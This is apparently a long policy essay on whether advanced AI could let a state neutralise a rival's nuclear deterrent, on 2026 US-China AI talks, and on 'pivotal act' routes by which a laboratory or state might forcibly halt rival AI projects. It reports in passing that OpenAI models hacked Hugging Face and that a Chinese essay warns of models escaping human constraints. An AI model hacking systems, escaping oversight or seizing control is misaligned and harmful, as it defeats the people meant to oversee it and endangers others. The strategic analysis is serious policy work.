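Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers have to rely mainly on sound, but the sea is noisy and distorts it, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one submarine has probably failed.

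AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, which human analysts could never do. Pimpale would add large constellations of radar and laser satellites, which can detect submerged submarines in some conditions, and underwater drones to follow a submarine once it is found. Drones have trouble operating on their own, but he expects AI to solve this. Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could field enough drones. Most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, and complete coverage would mean putting sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

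A country whose submarines were being hunted would also respond. It could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or use its own sensors to guard the waters near home, where Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could move into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

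Hiding has sometimes failed temporarily. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable to AI. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. AI is good at recognising known objects in large numbers of images, and it could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search.

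A country can protect its mobile missile launchers cheaply, and without advanced AI, by hanging netting over its roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but points out that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attack without warning might catch them there.

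AI can also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that imitate missile submarines and fake images inserted into an enemy's satellite feed. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", making battlefields harder to see and so preserving deterrence.

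The main obstacle to targeting mobile launchers is intelligence. Better software could help quickly by analyzing images and signals that a government already has. Finding submarines is also an industrial problem, because someone has to build, launch and maintain the sensors.

In both cases the attack has to work almost perfectly. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, the attacker would need about 99.99 per cent reliability against each one, if the outcomes were independent. It could not measure that reliability beforehand, because it could not rehearse the attack on the real arsenal. Fearon thinks even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the odds of success for a one-off operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI's report of where every Chinese warhead was. If the report were wrong, the president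 might find out only when the surviving missiles struck in retaliation.

### Shooting down what survives

A good enough missile defence would let an attacker tolerate some mistakes. The defence would have to detect the launch, follow perhaps hundreds of objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound, pick out the real warheads and hit them in under half an hour. By Pimpale's figures, the United States today has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target.

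Decoys are the main reason this is so difficult. Suppose six warheads came without decoys, and the United States fired seven interceptors at each. If every shot had an independent 55 per cent chance of hitting, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that any warhead got through. If each warhead instead came with ten decoys that the defence could not tell from the real thing, there would be 66 objects and 44 interceptors, and the chance of at least one warhead getting through would be above 99 per cent.

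AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from examples, and a rival can make those examples misleading by disguising its missile tests. Pimpale relies more on the number of interceptors. He thinks lower costs could put about 100,000 of them in orbit within a superpower's normal defence budget, but current cost estimates for missile defence are discouraging. SIPRI reports an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. Winter-Levy cites about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

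A rival could also evade missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. Fearon adds that a desperate state might try to smuggle weapons in. Even a perfect missile defence would therefore leave some risk of retaliation, though these substitutes are probably less dependable than an ordinary missile force.

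The main obstacles to missile defence are production and time. A design protects nobody until factories have built the interceptors and rockets have launched them, and the nuclear powers have a poor record with large projects. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that the new American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over budget, while Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule. AI might have prevented some of Sentinel's problems, which came partly from poor cost forecasts, but it would have helped less with Sarmat's repeated failures in flight. Pimpale himself notes that research can eventually go no faster than people can run experiments. Rivals would also see 100,000 interceptors being launched and would have years to respond.

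### Interfering with command and control

An attacker might instead try to keep the other side's leaders from learning of the attack or ordering a response. The networks that carry warnings and orders are large and deliberately redundant. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network, and the Modern War Institute counts more than 250. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

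Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation and could even trigger it, because some countries have planned for losing their leadership. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order them to fire. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, the "dead hand" system that passes on authority to launch if a nuclear strike disables the leadership.

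Cyberattacks are the most uncertain part of the subject. AISI's test of OpenAI's models on an undefended network suggests that AI is making intrusion easier. But governments keep much of their nuclear equipment disconnected from the internet, and Fearon recommends isolating it more rigorously and protecting the remaining radio links with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Isolation can fail, as it did when Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges. An attacker would still need to know a great deal about secret systems, could not safely test its software on them, and would be more likely to be discovered the longer it stayed inside.

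Pimpale disagrees less with his critics about interference than about the other methods. He thinks it could confuse early warning and delay retaliation, especially by submarines, but probably could not stop a prepared country from retaliating. Extra buried cables, for example, would be a cheap way to protect communications with missile silos. On either view, interference might give an attacker time to do something else, such as destroying mobile launchers, but relying on it would be very risky.

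The obstacle here is mostly intelligence rather than industrial capacity. A vulnerability in old military software might give an attacker a sudden advantage that satellites could not detect, but the owner could remove it just as suddenly by patching the software.

### How many warheads would get through

The calculation is unforgiving even for a very successful attacker. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an attacker destroys 99 per cent of them, leaving six. If defences stop each survivor with 90 per cent probability, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

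1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

This example is close to China's present position, but the odds depend a good deal on the size of the arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads. Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, so the United States has roughly 3,700. SIPRI thinks North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads, and that China could have more than 1,000 by 2030.

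| Arsenal | Warheads | Average number left after 99 per cent are destroyed | Chance that at least one gets through a 90 per cent defence | Interception rate needed for a 99 per cent chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 0.6 | 6% | 98.3% |
| China, January 2026 | 620 | 6.2 | 48% | 99.8% |
| China, possibly by 2030 | 1,000 | 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| United States | 3,700 | 37 | 98% | 99.97% |
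| Russia | 4,400 | 44 | 99% | 99.98% |

China's planned growth alone would raise the attacker's risk from about a half to about two-thirds. Against Russia, the same attack and defence would let more than four warheads through on average.

But a country could not fire its whole stockpile at once. Kristensen and Korda think China has deployed at most about 34 warheads and stores nearly all the rest separately from their missiles. If China were attacked by surprise, it would therefore have few weapons ready to fire, although crews might later fit surviving warheads to surviving missiles.

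Warheads also tend to survive in groups. If an attacker fails to find a submarine carrying twelve warheads, all twelve survive, and the chance of at least one getting through the same defence is 72 per cent. Interception attempts may also succeed or fail together, since a decoy that works once will probably work again. If all six attempts in the first example had the same outcome, the attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping every warhead and a 10 per cent chance of being hit by all six.

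Whether any government would accept such odds is a political question that strategists have debated for decades. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little if the rest can still ruin the attacker. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

### Facts in dispute and assumptions about AI

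If anything, Pimpale assumes a less capable AI than his critics do. His argument requires only an AI that works like a fast, tireless colleague, whereas Fearon deliberately includes superintelligence and still expects deterrence to hold.

The factual dispute is whether hiding and deceiving will stay cheaper than finding and intercepting. Fearon and Winter-Levy expect a threatened state to keep adding decoys, dispersing its weapons and inventing other ways to deliver them. Pimpale replies that an attacker with much better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next. The history of the Cold War supports Fearon and Winter-Levy, but neither superpower then had anything like the research advantage Pimpale assumes. Governments could test parts of the question now by using AI to look for their own submarines, or by tracking whether AI lowers the price of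 satellites and interceptors.

Other differences come from assumptions about how suddenly AI improves. Winter-Levy argues that if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, there is a temporary window in which the leader may be able to do things that would be impossible a few years later. He and Lalwani accept that their conclusion could change if AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, although armed forces would still need time to test and adopt whatever it invented. Pimpale's scenario also needs such a window, but one that develops more slowly and stays open for years.

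Fearon objects to arguments in which AGI can do anything, which he calls "Calvinball" after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash the officers who control a country's missiles, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems. Geist goes further, arguing from theoretical computer science that no computer could combine sensor data well enough for a reliable disarming strike, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

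The sceptics seem to have the better case when the arsenal is large and varied, like Russia's, because many different things would have to work at once to defeat it. Pimpale's case is stronger for a smaller force that is slow to adapt. But if an American government used his strategy to protect a pivotal act and wanted to stop projects in both Russia and China, it would have to neutralise both countries' weapons. A Chinese government would have to consider Britain and France, which have treaty obligations to defend the United States.

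His route is also of little use to a private laboratory, because it requires several years to build satellites, interceptors and missiles that only a superpower could afford. A laboratory would need an AI that could paralyse arsenals through software alone, or inventions as radical as Yudkowsky's tiny machines, and the evidence for either is much weaker than the evidence for cheaper rockets.

### The danger before disarmament is possible

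Fear of losing its deterrent can be enough to make a state behave dangerously. Pimpale expects governments that foresee this loss to build more weapons, shorten the time allowed for decisions, and rely more on launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed). They might also target one another's satellites, chip factories and AI projects. A reader of his article commented that this could happen well before the mid-2030s, since both sides need only start acting as if a disarming strike might work.

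Two cases show how a government that doubts its deterrent might respond, though neither shows that AI has already prompted such a response. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon. China is developing an early-warning system and has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, which Kristensen and Korda interpret as an attempt to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

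Several of these responses make accidents more likely. A launcher that drives faster to avoid detection is more likely to crash. A submarine that sends fewer signals to stay hidden is also harder to recall. An officer with delegated authority to launch may misread what is happening. In 2022 North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

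Each change may look sensible to the government that makes it, but two countries trying to protect their deterrents can both end up in greater danger. As an invented example, suppose two rivals each loosen their launch rules and so raise their own yearly chance of a mistaken launch from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them fires by mistake rises from about 0.2 per cent to about 2 per cent.

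Fear could also lead to a deliberate attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, raises the possibility that states would feel pressure to use their weapons before AI helped an enemy find and destroy them. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and is more concerned about a crisis or the beginning of a war, when each side may attack because it expects the other to. The Modern War Institute suggests, however, that uncertainty about the nuclear balance may discourage an attack, because an attacker that cannot trust its information about the enemy's forces has reason to wait.

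A worried government can watch interceptors and satellites going up and estimate how many years its deterrent has left. It probably could not see the United States improve the software that reads its existing satellite images, and Winter-Levy warns that such a breakthrough might stay invisible to America's rivals. Chinese planners would therefore have to prepare before they had any evidence, perhaps for a breakthrough that never came. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellites and interceptors, but limiting better software would be much harder, and he sees little reason for the leading country to sign.

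## Whether Washington and Beijing will accept limits

Pimpale sees little reason for a country in the lead to sign limits that would protect its rival, and in 2026 the United States signed none. But Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By early December their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The American side says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The two governments have not agreed on any limit to how capable their AI may become.

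### The September summit in Washington

After Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They had tried this once before, in 2024. Beijing treated the earlier dialogue as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like its climate talks with Washington, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side and treated the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk.

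In 2026 economic officials led the AI talks between the two countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before the September summit and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue.

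Both governments announced two main AI results from the summit: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI, so the title doesn't mean that either government expects or fears AI far beyond human ability. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

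*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

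Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to escalate by accident.

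In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a similar accident had hit a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have wanted to know at once whether Washington had ordered the attack. Beijing would have found a prompt warning easier to believe than an explanation given after Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion, though the warning would not have proved American innocence.

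The channel is much less useful against deliberate sabotage. A government that has secretly ruined a rival's training run does not want to report it. If a private laboratory attempted a pivotal act without telling Washington, American officials would have nothing to report until the damage had begun.

### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in control of the technology. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

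The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving a broad version, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and a narrower one, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the broad rule but probably not the narrower one.

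The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but Xinhua reported no agreement about military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

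Even the broad rule would not address most of the dangers in this debate. A general who orders an AI to disable every large data centre in a rival country, and lets it choose the method, has involved a human, and so has a president who orders a missile strike on a suspected training run. The rule would usefully forbid an AI from starting a war on its own authority, but it would permit a preventive attack, a campaign of sabotage or a state-run pivotal act.

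Such a promise would also be very hard to verify, because a foreign inspector outside a command post cannot tell whether the officer at the screen weighs each recommendation or merely clicks to accept it. The two countries made a similar promise in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan thinks China's statement after the September summit echoes that one. Perry World House notes that governments have disavowed launch decisions by AI relatively easily but have not yet made formal commitments to renounce them.

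Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce on the agenda. The action plan on "strategic stability" that they agreed to draw up in Shenzhen could include AI, but Bessent has described his approach to the meeting only as "very realistic".

### What each government has committed to

A government can talk about AI without promising to report accidents, and it can restrict how its army uses AI without slowing research at all. By early December 2026 the two countries had got further with the cheaper commitments than with the expensive ones:

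| Commitment | What the governments have agreed | Whether the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Both confirm the dialogue, and China counts the September exchange in New York as its first session | Yes, because each can see whether the other attends |
| Notifying | Both confirm a channel for incidents, but have not said publicly what counts as one | Only if it learns of an unreported incident in some other way |
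| Limiting military use | Bessent reports a rule on human involvement, which Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include | No, because they have announced no means of checking |
| Limiting development | Nothing | There is nothing to check |

Only the last of these would remove the reason for a preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. A telephone line to the people building an American superintelligence does little for a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to it. Talks and notifications could still help indirectly by giving officials practice in dealing with each other before they attempt anything like the MIRI agreement, though nothing obliges them to go that far.

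### Trump and the American companies

The main obstacle in Washington is the president. On 11 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, reports that 1,134 laboratory employees had already signed a July letter urging Washington to develop ways to control how fast AI advances. On 13 September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that people were raising dangers that would not happen.

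Trump kept to this position through the summit. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his talks with Xi he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". At the beginning of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation on AI safety despite the progress at the summit. In his view, a country in the lead should not share its technology.

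That view rules out one remedy for preventive war. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hoped that a leading America could calm its rivals by sharing the benefits of AI, and a president who won't share them leaves China with more to lose. Trump's slogan also contradicts the assumption behind Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, that winning the race alone is worth little. Better inspections would therefore not be enough to persuade someone who sees only gains in winning the race to accept limits. He would first have to believe that the winner might start a war or lose control of the AI.

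The executives have tried to make that second case. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

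A slowdown by companies is the closest 2026 has come to a limit on AI development, but it gives Beijing little assurance. Chinese analysts cannot inspect the laboratories, and the same executives cite competition with China as a reason to keep building. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) notes that Amodei paired his call with a warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements for companies. In early October he announced an accord to address concerns about AI, which the leaders of six large American technology companies signed but no Chinese company has joined.

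Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a treaty. A treaty could bind both governments, but the US Constitution requires the president to make it and two-thirds of the senators voting to consent. Congress can pass domestic limits over a president's veto, but it needs the president to negotiate with Beijing.

Meanwhile, the United States is limiting China's AI without its consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. Bessent saw no conflict between these restrictions and the rule on military AI. He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

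Chip controls slow a rival's development, and so may delay when either side has a dangerous system. But a government held back by another country's laws has not accepted a limit, and it will look for ways around those laws. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply chain. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, the sales records that MIRI's inspectors would rely on will cover fewer of its chips.

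### What China wants

Chinese leaders sound more willing to accept limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Trump's opposition to guardrails with Xi's remark at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

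The most striking evidence is an essay published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, but party officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas are acceptable, so it at least makes the subject easier to raise in Beijing.

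This does not mean China would accept a halt. The country that is behind loses less by calling for restraint, particularly if the restraint falls mainly on the country that is ahead. Xi also came to Washington wanting looser chip controls, which would speed up Chinese AI. According to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an important way to advance AI, which is different from restraining it.

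Beijing is also building a coalition. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Roytburg reads this as barely disguised criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. An agreement that let the United States and China decide who may buy AI chips would have to overcome the same suspicion among the countries China is courting.

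If Chinese leaders come to believe the Qiushi essay, they may be more willing to negotiate but also more willing to sabotage an American project. Clark feared such sabotage from leaders who understand powerful AI. The risk of sabotage makes the absence of agreed limits more dangerous.

### Whether nuclear risk is among their reasons

Sources on the two governments' positions do mention nuclear danger, but usually as a narrower worry than the one that counts against pivotal acts. Lonergan thinks both governments are concerned about AI's part in decisions to use nuclear weapons. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper, which warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and upset the global strategic balance. *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao, 2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, lists nuclear decision-making among the high-risk areas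 that AI is entering.

These writers fear that AI will make a nuclear crisis more likely or harder to control. Someone who shares that fear can still want to win the AI race, because the obvious remedy is to keep AI out of launch decisions while improving it everywhere else. The argument for stopping short of superintelligence depends on a further premise, that a bid for dominance could itself provoke a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise, but neither Trump nor Xi has given it as a reason for the 2026 agreements. Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Those aims are compatible with the premise but don't depend on it.

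The phrase "strategic stability" could mislead here, because nuclear strategists use it for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, while Xi uses it for the whole US-China relationship. In Shenzhen he discussed it alongside trade, narcotics, online fraud and Taiwan. Officials may say more about nuclear war in private. On the public evidence, nuclear risk helps explain why the two countries will discuss human control over weapons, but it does little to explain their attitude to limiting AI itself.

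Analysts told ABC News that extinction and AI-assisted terrorism are dangers the United States and China share, but they thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their past praise of AI's value for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Arms control after Cuba and after New START

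The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, because the superpowers also began with communication. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel still has no published list of incidents that require notification. An obvious entry would be the sudden failure of AI systems that a country's nuclear command depends on.

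But getting from the hotline to inspections took 25 years. The first limits on the number of missile launchers came in 1972, and INF Treaty inspectors began work in 1988. At that pace, an AI channel agreed in 2026 would lead to inspections in about 2051, more than two decades after Brundage's forecast date.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withdrawn from military contacts when it is displeased, and Washington would most need the AI channel at such a moment.

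It is also unclear whether AI will produce a crisis that makes limits more likely. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow but left both governments intact. An AI incident might be too small to change Trump's mind or, if it began with a country's data centres being disabled, too large for the governments to contain. In Tan's model, a warning shot can also raise everyone's estimate of the danger without weakening the incentive to race.

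Existing arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, ended without consensus for the third consecutive time, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. France plans to enlarge its arsenal, and in July China carried out only its third missile test into the Pacific since the 1980s.

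Perry World House attributes New START's end partly to Russia's war in Ukraine and partly to American worries about the growing arsenal of China, which the treaty did not cover. A limit on AI that bound only the United States and China would also be vulnerable to a rising outsider. Scher and colleagues expected someone else to catch up within perhaps a couple of years, and either partner could then cite the newcomer as a reason to leave.

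Perry World House is nevertheless hopeful about agreements on AI in nuclear forces, and thinks they may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so a rule about military use would govern systems that change over years, not months. This is its answer to critics, who often say that AI moves too fast for treaties. Companies also develop much AI, and their standards and testing methods are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

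This is a good argument for turning Bessent's rule into a written commitment, but it cannot be extended to limits on development, where the speed of laboratories matters rather than the speed of armies. A rule about who may authorise a missile launch could stay the same for decades while models improved, but a ceiling on training would need revising whenever somebody found a better algorithm.

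## What each route requires in capability margin and political legitimacy

Without an agreed ceiling on AI, anyone trying to stop dangerous projects today would have to act against the wishes of Washington, Beijing or both. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* proposed that a realistic plan for doing this needs both technical and political ability, and more of one if it has less of the other. Someone with unlimited technical ability, who could build an aligned "Jupiter Brain" (an imaginary planet-sized computer) in a basement, would need no political ability, and someone with unlimited political ability would need no technology, but the commenter thought neither extreme plausible.

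The commenter pointed out that a weaker, less general AI is easier to align and test, so an AI should have no more power than its job requires, much as a phone app should have as few permissions as practical. A plan with wide political support can work with a weaker AI, so even someone who doesn't care about legitimacy has a safety reason to seek support.

### Whether consent can replace capability

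The tradeoff that matters here is between capability and legitimacy, meaning consent. Legitimacy is different from what the commenter calls political ability. The commenter's example of unlimited political ability is Xi Jinping curing ageing and leading the Chinese Communist Party to take over the world. He would have plenty of power over people but not the consent of the countries he conquered, and those with nuclear weapons could still fire them.

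An actor needs no means of overpowering a government that consents, but it still needs something close to a perfect disarming strike if even one nuclear state refuses. In the earlier arithmetic for a laboratory's pivotal act, a 99 per cent chance of stopping retaliation by all nine nuclear states requires about 99.9 per cent reliability against each. If eight of the nine consented, which would be an extraordinary diplomatic achievement, the actor would still need 99 per cent reliability against the ninth. The tolerable failure rate against that state would rise from about one in 900 to one in 100.

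This slightly understates the value of partial support. A government opposed by the other eight nuclear-armed states may be less willing to retaliate, and supporters can contribute sensors, bases and control over chip sales. The difficulty also depends on which state holds out, since Russia has about seventy times as many warheads as North Korea. Still, consent from allies cannot substitute for consent from the state being disarmed.

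Getting consent is also a problem. Another commenter objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because people who favour pivotal acts usually imagine a world where most institutions don't share their fear. Telling a worried laboratory that stopping AI is the United Nations' job doesn't help if it can't make the United Nations care. The objection is fair about a small team's options, but it doesn't make the team's technical plan any more likely to work.

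An actor with a large enough capability margin to defeat a rival's nuclear forces might not need the rival's consent, but the rival can attack before the actor reaches that margin. The actor also depends on people at home and abroad, including the staff who run the AI and the Taiwanese and Dutch companies in its chip supply chain. Barnett and Scher list several ways an American national project could build superintelligence and still fail. For example, its leaders might decline to use the AI for fear of abusing their power, or the measures needed to secure the world might be too invasive to be politically acceptable.

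### The four routes compared

| Route | Margin needed over rival AI | Ability needed to prevent retaliation | Whose consent it needs | If the attempt half succeeds | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory acting alone | Enough to stop every other project before any of them finishes | Near-perfect, against up to nine states | Its staff's, and in practice its host government's | Surviving projects speed up, and the host country may face attack | As long as the laboratory keeps enforcing the ban |
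| A state or coalition in the lead | Years, if it means to use force; less if it means to bargain | Near-perfect for force; its existing deterrent is enough for bargaining | Its own institutions' and its allies'; its rivals' too if it bargains | A frightened rival still has working missiles | As long as the lead, or the bargain, holds |
| Threats of sabotage | None; it works best near parity | A second-strike force, and sabotage mild enough not to provoke a nuclear reply | No formal consent, but leaders on both sides must accept being vulnerable | The project is late, better defended and harder to see | Probably some years |
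| A verified agreement | None | None between members that comply; a good deal against a violator | The United States' and China's, then that of every country able to build advanced AI | Outsiders or cheats catch up, and members may leave | Possibly decades, if the research ban works |

A laboratory acting alone needs a capability margin long enough to design the act, carry it out and make it last, because a rival project that finishes in the meantime could resist. In principle it needs no government's permission, but its host government could arrest the staff or cut off the electricity. A partial success might be worse than none. Suppose an American laboratory destroyed 90 per cent of AI hardware in the United States, where it has good information, but only half of China's. On Epoch AI's figures, the American share would fall from 72 to 7.2 per cent of the original total and the Chinese share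 from 10 to 5 per cent. The United States would go from having about seven times as much hardware as China to less than one and a half times as much, and China would have a reason to retaliate.

The lead a state or coalition needs depends on what it plans to do with it. If it plans to disable Chinese projects by force, it has to prevent retaliation about as reliably as a laboratory would have to. If it plans to negotiate from strength, its nuclear weapons protect it during the talks, and it needs only enough of a lead to offer something worth having. Barnett and Scher count a superintelligence that cannot prevent a second strike as one of the project's possible failures. That would be bad but recoverable, because the state would still have its army, its diplomats and a very useful AI. Control by force would end when the rival caught up, but a bargain could last longer if both sides came to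 depend on it.

**Threats of sabotage.** A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without having better AI, but it needs access to the project. It also has to act within what Barnett and Scher call *breakout time*, the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If the sabotage only partly succeeds, the project restarts behind better defences. The regime lasts only while large projects remain easy to detect and damage.

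A verified agreement itself requires no capability margin, because two governments can stop together whatever the gap between them. Retaliation becomes an issue only if somebody breaks the rules, and then it depends on who did. If the agreement fails after a few years, the members will have gained time for safety research and learned a great deal about each other's hardware. They could use that knowledge to negotiate again, but they could also use it to target each other's declared data centres.

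### Rivals a few months apart

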